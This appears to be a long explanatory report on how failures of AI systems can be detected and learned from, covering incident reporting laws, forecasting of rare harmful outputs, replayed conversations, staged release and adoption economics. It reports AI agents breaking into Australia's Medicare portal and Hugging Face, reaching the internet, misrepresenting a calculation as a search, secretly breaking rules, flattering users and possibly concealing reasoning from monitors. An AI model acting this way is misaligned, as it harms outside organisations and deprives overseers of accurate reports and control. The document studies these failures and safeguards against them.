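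Sentinel provides more cases to study but doesn't follow patients for longer, so it would have struggled with the 19-year delay of DES. From 2022 to 2024 the FDA recorded 134 safety concerns that the system's main tools couldn't assess. Leaving aside those about pregnancy, 60 needed clinical details such as laboratory results, 43 involved conditions that billing codes don't describe well, and 25 needed longer follow-up, mostly because cancers take so long to develop.

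AI developers could copy the design. Each would run the same search on its own users' conversations and return only totals, so outsiders could compare products without reading anyone's messages. But conversations usually don't show what happened to the user afterwards, as insurance claims do for patients.

### Reports of near misses

Aviation collects reports of events that almost became accidents. After an airliner crashed in 1974, United Airlines said that some of its crews had also misunderstood the wording of approach clearances, and that it had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975 but received no reports in six months, and the pilots' union said that reports couldn't go to the regulator.

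AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting safety reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System keeps reports confidential, and the FAA waives some penalties for pilots who file them. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes. Confidentiality and the waivers raise the share of events that people report, and near misses give analysts many more events to study.

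Suppose there is one accident per 100,000 flights and 100 near misses for every accident. It takes about 300,000 flights to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an accident, but only 3,000 to have the same chance of seeing a near miss. If pilots report one near miss in ten, it takes 30,000 flights to have that chance of seeing a reported one, which is still a tenth of the number needed for an accident.

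The number of reports is a poor measure of how often things go wrong. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* notes that pilots often file to qualify for the penalty waiver, so the count partly reflects how much they fear a penalty. A reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that people have wrongly treated the reports as a statistically valid sample. In 1997, NASA began a separate survey of aviation workers to try to measure rates directly. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), an assessment by Congress's audit office, reports that NASA expected the survey to become permanent but cut it back in January 2007, before it had met its goals.

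An AI company that reports its own failures faces the same difficulty as the pilots. California's complaint against OpenAI uses facts that came from the company, and other developers may conclude that it is safer not to look closely for failures. A rule like aviation's would protect a company that promptly reports a near miss, but leave it fully liable if somebody is hurt. Reports would need to go to a recipient that companies trust, and "near miss" would need a definition that companies couldn't use to cover real harm.

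### What AI developers must report

Three laws require AI companies to report some failures. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train. The European Union's AI Act has one reporting rule for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

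| | California | New York | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | frontier developers | frontier developers | the system's provider | the model's provider |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services | national authorities | the EU's AI Office |
| What | critical safety incidents | critical safety incidents | serious harm to people, property or the environment, breakdown of vital infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | serious incidents |
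| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure | without undue delay |
| What the public sees | summary report from 2027 | yearly report by the office | no general duty to publish | no general duty to publish |
| Status in December 2026 | in force since January 2026 | starts 1 January 2027 | postponed in practice | in force since August 2025 |

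The New York deadline is taken from the law firm Fisher Phillips's description of the act as the governor signed it in December 2025. The final version followed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The European Commission had planned for reporting for high-risk AI systems to begin in August 2026. Callahan (2026), in *EU’s AI Act ‘Teeth Pulled’ by Digital Omnibus Deferring High-Risk Obligations*, reports that the EU then postponed the duties for these systems by 16 months. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028. The reporting rule covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

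These laws shorten only the delay after a developer learns of a failure. Once OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach, it took 29 days to tell Australia. A 15-day limit would have saved 14 of those days and a 72-hour limit 26, but neither would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed. The report would have gone to a state office in the United States rather than to the agency whose portal was open.

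The Medicare breach may not count under California's law, which covers stolen models and loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It covers models that deceive their developers if the deception makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. Most of the 2026 break-ins injured nobody, as far as outsiders know.

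The public won't learn much from California's reports either, because nobody can obtain them through a public records request (CalMatters, 2025). They go to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. The state's first summary is due in 2027, so there are no official totals yet to show whether developers are complying. New York's law has not taken effect, so compliance can't be measured there yet.

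In the statute as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the short form covers the date of the event, the reason it qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Like the public incident databases, the form leaves out runs without trouble, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Companies object more to broad or duplicated duties than to a form like this. New York's governor said the original bill imposed broad obligations without being specific enough, and the amendments bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In Europe, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) asks for a single entry point for incident reports, which would save companies work without hiding any failures. Davis Polk notes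 that New York's office may also accept federal reporting standards in place of its own.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

All these reports arrive after something has gone wrong. Testers would prefer to find rare failures beforehand, but an ordinary test discards information about near misses. If a chatbot refuses 1,000 requests for dangerous instructions, the tester records 1,000 passes, even though some of the requests may have nearly worked.

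In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate an elicitation probability p for each request, or query. This is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A language model calculates a probability for each word it might write next, so testers can work out the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for the model to give it. The forecast then takes four steps.

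1. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the tiny probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note what fraction of all the queries scored at least as high. With 1,000 queries, the top score has a fraction of 1/1,000 and the tenth has 10/1,000.
3. Plot the logarithm of that fraction against the score, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score there back into a probability.

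The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. It shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. One of these, the Gumbel pattern, produces a straight line on this plot. The most dangerous query among n then has a probability p(n) that satisfies

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k),

where the fitted line determines C and k. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

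Suppose that the most dangerous of 100 queries works once in 100 million tries (10⁻⁸), and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in a million (10⁻⁶). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so it should shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | How often the most dangerous one works | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
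| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 | forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failure. But the forecast implies that a million users' queries would probably include one that an attacker could repeat a few hundred times to get a failure.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results for the remaining queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of models and sample sizes, 72 percent were that close. Some misses were large enough to bring the average error,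 measured on a logarithmic scale, to a factor of about 50.

The method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests predicted the chance of one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same instructions in many different words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that this chance stands in for the full probability of harm, which takes a lot of computation to measure by sampling. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and counted any that contained a key term. In 75 percent of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would work more than half the time.

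The forecast assumes users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, only more of them, but real attackers learn from their failures and change what they ask. The line also depends on only ten points, so an unlucky sample can tilt it. Jones and colleagues tested it over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight over billions.

Newer methods try to measure small probabilities with less testing. In importance sampling, testers use an altered copy of the model that fails more often, and give each failure less weight to compensate. If the copy gives a certain harmful answer 10,000 times as often as the original, each such answer counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes erratic or collapses if the copy rarely produces some of the failures the original can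 produce.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers with the original model instead of an altered copy, and regularly shift computing effort to the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in failure. Another approach is to search for inputs that trigger a failure. But for the rarest failures the search often finds none and so gives an estimate of zero (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026), which a tester could easily mistake for evidence that the model is safe.

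### Replaying real conversations

All of these methods need testers to say what failure they are looking for. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to look for unexpected failures too. OpenAI takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then search the replacements for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new kinds.

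OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations in this way and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Half of its estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the rates it measured after release. OpenAI established only in hindsight that the audit would also have caught the one new misbehaviour the company found in that traffic, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

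The forecast for the same misbehaviour had the largest error. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast that it would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the true figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to fix. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But for misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about, the forecasts were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 comparisons.

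Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of them as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and nearly all traditional tests. Outsiders can use the method with public collections of conversations, but the typical error then rises from a factor of about 1.75 to 2.44.

OpenAI says the method can't measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit could occur 5,000 times a day.

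### How large and how long should a first stage be?

A company can also release a product to a limited group and wait before letting others have it. The group has to be large enough for the failure to occur, and the wait long enough for it to show. If a failure affects a share p of users and people report a share r of cases, the group needs about 3/(rp) users for a 95 percent chance of at least one report, by the rule of three.

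For the food supplement that eventually harmed 10 percent of its users, the answer depends heavily on the wait.

| Length of the first stage | Share harmed by then | Users needed if everyone reports | Users needed if 6% report | Eventually harmed in the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | no number is enough | no number is enough | |
| 2 years | 1% | 300 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 3 years | 4% | 75 | 1,250 | 125 |
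| 4 years | 10% | 30 | 500 | 50 |

Enrolling more people can't replace the first year of waiting, because nobody falls ill during that year. After that, a longer stage needs fewer people and harms fewer of them. Better reporting helps even more. If everyone who fell ill reported it, the two-year stage would need 300 users instead of 5,000, and 30 would eventually fall ill instead of 500.

A single report is enough reason to stop only if the harm hardly ever happens without the product. If 1 person in 100 has a heart attack each year, a first stage of 5,000 people would have about 50 heart attacks in a year even if the product were harmless, so a company that stopped at the first one would never release anything. The company can avoid this false alarm by choosing at random who gets the product first and comparing them with the people who are still waiting. For the drug like Vioxx in the earlier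 example, this comparison would take about 2,400 people in each group.

For a chatbot whose failures are immediate, the number of conversations matters more than the number of years. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and a million users each have ten conversations a week. If every failure comes to light, there is a 95 percent chance of seeing one within three weeks. If users report only one failure in a hundred, reaching the same chance takes nearly six years. An automated search that caught half of all failures would cut this to six weeks.

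### Harms that remain out of reach

Suppose that relying on chatbots slowly makes people worse at noticing mistakes. Nobody would report it, because the people affected would be the least likely to notice. Insurance records wouldn't show it either, because insurers have no code for it. Replayed conversations would look normal, since each answer might be fine on its own. A randomized comparison could detect the effect if somebody thought to measure it and kept some people away from chatbots for years.

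Replaying last month's conversations can't trigger a dormant fault like the one in the payroll program, and a forecast based on those conversations would miss it too. Engineers could find the payroll fault by reading the code, but they can't yet read a large language model that way.

A model might also hide what it is doing. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its checks rely on the reasoning models write before they answer, and that it could miss misbehaviour if future models reason less legibly or conceal their intentions. Checking more conversations wouldn't help if the graders misread them all in the same way.

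Finally, pooling, reporting and staged release can't help with a disaster that nobody survives, because they all depend on people acting after the first failure.

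## Should AI be deployed faster to learn from its failures, or slower?

Some failures of AI come to light only when people use it, which is a reason to release new systems quickly. It is also a reason to keep the number of users small until somebody has found the failures. Economic models support both sides. They differ mainly over whether society learns about a harm by using a technology or simply by waiting, and over whether people can stop using it once they know. (As before, calculations without a named source are worked examples.)

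### Learning by using

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a government that decides how much of the economy should use AI in each of two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The government initially believes that AI is harmful with probability µ, and it values the second period's results at a fraction δ of the first period's.

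If AI is harmful and a share x of the economy uses it in the first period, the government discovers the harm before the second period with probability x.

Suppose that b is 1, d is 4, δ is 0.9 and µ is 30 percent. A government that couldn't learn anything would stay away from AI, because the expected payoff in each period is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But full use in the first period shows whether AI is harmful. If people can then give it up, they lose nothing more in the harmful case, and there is a 70 percent chance that they go on to enjoy the benefit. The total is

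−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.43,

so the government should let everybody use AI at once, even though it expects the first period to go badly. In general, this is the best policy when µ is below

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

which is 39 percent here. Without learning, the limit is b/d, or 25 percent.

If people can't stop using AI once they adopt it, deploying it everywhere at once reveals the harm too late to avoid it. The government then often does best by first introducing AI in part of the economy, which may reveal the harm while the rest can still avoid it. Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers have a fixed chance of finding a harm whether or not anybody uses AI. The table compares these cases for a government that would use AI even if it couldn't learn about the harm (µ of 20 percent) and one that wouldn't (27 percent).

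| How the government learns | Can people stop using AI? | Best first-period use if harm is 20% likely | Best first-period use if harm is 27% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| it can't | yes or no | everybody | nobody |
| from use | yes | everybody | everybody |
| from use | no | 69% | 45% |
| from laboratory tests that find half of all harms | yes | everybody | nobody |
| from laboratory tests that find half of all harms | no | nobody | nobody |

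(These figures come from Gans's payoffs. Some formulas in the January 2024 version contain apparent slips, including a minus sign where the 39 percent limit needs a plus.)

A more worried government will try AI if it can learn from using it, whether or not it can later reverse the decision. Laboratory tests never give a government a reason to start early, and if the decision can't be reversed, they give even a more hopeful government a reason to wait.

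The argument for speed therefore depends on harms showing up in time. Gans assumes that full use always reveals them by the second period. If full use reveals an existing harm only with probability s, it is worthwhile for the government with a µ of 27 percent only when s is above 21 percent. At a µ of 30 percent, the threshold rises to 47 percent. For a harm like the DES cancers, which took about 19 years to appear, s would be zero if the period lasted only a few years. Faster adoption would then expose more people to the harm without revealing it any sooner.

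Laboratory tests can't show how people will adapt. In education, for example, Gans says generative AI may demotivate students by making them harder to assess, but may also give them new ways to learn over the longer term. He adds that discovering a harm helps little if there is nothing to switch to, and suggests funding alternative designs before anyone needs them. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. This recommendation is closer to the table's third row than to its second.

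### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favor slow deployment. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Every sector using it then suffers damage, and some can't switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed students' learning.

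A sector should switch when its extra output today is greater than

µ × λ × η × (the loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster).

Here µ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector couldn't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers µ, so more sectors can switch.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent, and a disaster that does happen takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The two technologies start out equally good, and the old one improves by 2 percent a year. The table applies Acemoglu and Lensman's equations to two growth rates for the new technology.

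| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is still to come | Sectors that should use the new technology if it improves by 2.6% a year | Sectors that should use it if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | none | none |
| 10 | 13% | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

A more capable technology should spread through the economy more slowly if it could cause a disaster that outweighs its benefits. The damage it could do grows with its abilities. When a technology improves quickly, most of its value also lies far in the future, so delaying adoption by a few years loses relatively little of it. In a sector where the damage would be smaller than the gains, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

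The second column of the table is the same for both technologies, and would be the same if nobody used either. At the lower growth rate, no sector should switch for the first 18 years, yet the probability of a disaster falls by more than half during those years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning doesn't depend on use, because they think people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for some dangers, since researchers can test before release whether a model helps hackers. It is much less plausible for a harm that appears only after millions of people have relied on chatbots for years. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and they leave experiments in a few sectors to future work.

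They also show that companies adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax the new technology, or ban it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. If people learn only from use, companies also have a reason to wait, because whoever goes first bears the risk and everyone else learns from the result. Gans points out that countries can learn from one another's AI policies in the same way, which usually leads to too little learning.

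### When everybody can wait for somebody else

The household that might have tried the first heat pump had a similar reason to hold back, but it had to choose when its turn came. *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners* (Frick and Ishii, 2024) models people who can delay the choice to see how others fare, and finds that better reporting of bad results may then benefit nobody.

Suppose a new eye operation is irreversible and is either good, worth 1 to each patient, or bad, worth −1. A bad operation occasionally leads to a complication that becomes public, and a good one never does, so people grow more confident while no complications are reported. If p is the probability that the operation is good, having it today is worth 2p − 1 on average.

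Let n be the number of people who have the operation each year, λ the chance that a bad operation leads to a public complication, and r the yearly rate at which people discount later benefits. Waiting has two effects.

- It saves a patient from a bad operation if a complication becomes public in the meantime. This is worth (1 − p)λn a year.
- It delays the expected benefit, which costs r(2p − 1) a year.

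If nobody went ahead, there would be no news to wait for. If everybody in a large population went ahead, there would be so much news that it would pay to wait for it. So some people have the operation while others hold off, in numbers that make the gain from waiting equal to its cost:

λn = r(2p − 1)/(1 − p).

With p = 0.6 and r = 5 percent, the right-hand side is 0.025. If one bad operation in 10,000 leads to a public complication, 250 people a year go ahead. If better reporting raises that to one in 5,000, only 125 do. Either way, if the operation is bad, people have a 2.5 percent chance a year of finding out at that stage.

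Once some people are already waiting for others' results, further improvements in reporting make more people wait, and on average nobody gains. Frick and Ishii call this a saturation effect. When people are equally happy to go ahead or wait, waiting must be worth the same as having the operation today. At the start, that value is 2p − 1 = 0.2, which depends on people's initial beliefs and not on how well complications are reported. Better reporting slows learning at first, because fewer people go ahead, and speeds it up only later. If a few people are more impatient than the rest, the early slowdown can leave them worse off.

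The effect occurs only if people are patient, the population is large enough and the news is mainly bad. It disappears if the only news is about successes, because someone already willing to have an operation gains nothing by waiting to hear that it works. It also disappears if people can coordinate, because they can then agree that enough of them should go first. Frick and Ishii cite Bandiera and Rasul's study of a new crop in Mozambique, where farmers who knew many adopters were sometimes less likely to try the crop at first.

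This is a weak argument against publishing AI failures. Many customers can cancel an AI service within a month, so they have less reason to wait than a patient does. A hospital that rebuilds its work around an AI system, however, may be in the same position as the patient. The quality of the operation also stays constant in the model, whereas an AI company can use a report to correct the fault. And slower adoption isn't always a loss, because it also means fewer people adopt a bad product.

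### OpenAI's case for learning from release

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, studying how people use it and applying the lessons to the next one. *How we think about safety and alignment* says this approach depends on continuous progress. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, its failures can help developers anticipate what the next one might do. If abilities could jump suddenly, developers would have to treat today's systems with far more caution than their apparent power warrants. OpenAI says it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it held that view at the time.

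The argument also depends on releases being reversible. OpenAI (2024) made this point when explaining to a US government agency why it had kept control of GPT-3. A company can change or withdraw access to a model on its own computers, but it can't recall the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once others have copies. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo harm it has already done, however, and OpenAI makes an exception for such cases. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among the criteria for risks that the company prepares for in advance.

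OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) restated the case more narrowly. Staff had been using a model designed to work alone for long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of checking one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged what they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. The company concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it has to combine testing with limited, monitored use and be able to pause.

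This is good evidence that a small first stage can reveal what tests miss. But one of the failures had already reached a public website, so limiting the number of users hadn't kept the effects inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, before any release. A staged release can't protect outsiders from a system that can reach them during testing.

OpenAI has since slowed down. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to release, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new monitoring, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert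 is a false alarm. The system adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

OpenAI paused training again after another agent reached the internet in September. It resumed on 1 October without a live internet connection, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides development into research, use by its own staff and wider release, with a safety review between stages. The company says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

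OpenAI now relies more on what Gans calls lab learning before it turns to learning by use. This makes early failures easier to contain, but the first stage reveals less about how a model behaves on the real internet. The approach works only if OpenAI notices warning signs and stops, even when stopping sets it back. California alleges in its lawsuit that the company put growth and speed ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine models and safeguards inside OpenAI, which should make it harder for the company to overlook a failure or keep quiet about one.

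### Can society recover from what it learns?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because organisations change slowly and are careful where mistakes have serious consequences. They favour resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, over attempts to confine powerful AI to a few trusted developers. They argue that such attempts would leave society depending on those developers never to fail. Resilience works if harms appear gradually and people can repair the damage. Gans's model supports learning by use under the same conditions.

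The incidents of 2026 are the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. An agent entered Australia's Medicare portal although nobody in Australia had chosen to deploy it there, so organisations' slow adoption of AI gave no protection. The agency did recover within days of hearing from OpenAI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope, but such resilience depends on somebody noticing the failure and reporting it.

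In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth argues that if developers can see each failure and try again, they will probably solve the problems of AI eventually. He concludes that safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where nobody notices a failure, or notices it too late. AI ability might jump so fast that developers get no second attempt, or a system might behave well until nobody can stop it. Developers might also train a system on human approval and so teach it to hide its faults. The GPT-4o update that flattered its users was a mild and easily recognised example of this last case.

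Wentworth argues about where researchers should direct their efforts, but doesn't show how likely any of these cases is. The argument's weakest point is the assumption that people will fix the failures they can see. OpenAI, for example, held the records of the Medicare breach for weeks before searching them. Developers can also learn something about deception from weaker systems, as Schoen and colleagues did when they found models secretly breaking rules. But such experiments can't settle what a far more capable system would do if it could recognise every test.

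### How much evidence should come first?

Anyone who wants to learn from failures must also decide what to do before many have occurred. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticises the company's account of iterative deployment, which he argues subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He also accuses OpenAI of rewriting its history. OpenAI's 2024 comment gives this accusation some support, since it describes the release of GPT-2 as a series of stages with time to evaluate each one, which sounds much like iterative deployment.

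In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell object to governments demanding strong evidence of harm before regulating. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such demands to delay action. Their argument is strongest when harms are delayed or hidden and the companies hold the records, because a lack of evidence may then mean only that nobody has looked. They want the first rules to help people identify and study the risks.

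The amount of evidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do. Suppose an AI system might cause £100 million of damage. A reporting rule that costs £1 million and would prevent the damage is worth it if the probability of harm is above 1 percent. A ban that costs £50 million in lost benefits is worth it only if that probability is above 50 percent. A government that thinks harm is 10 percent likely should therefore require reports, even though it doesn't yet have a good case for a ban.

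The best argument against a general policy of caution is that waiting can hurt people too. If Waymo's crash figures are right, human drivers would have had about 840 more injury crashes than its taxis over the same distance. Waymo still can't prove statistically that its taxis have a lower death rate. If a regulator had required that proof before allowing them on the road, they could never have driven the miles needed to provide it.
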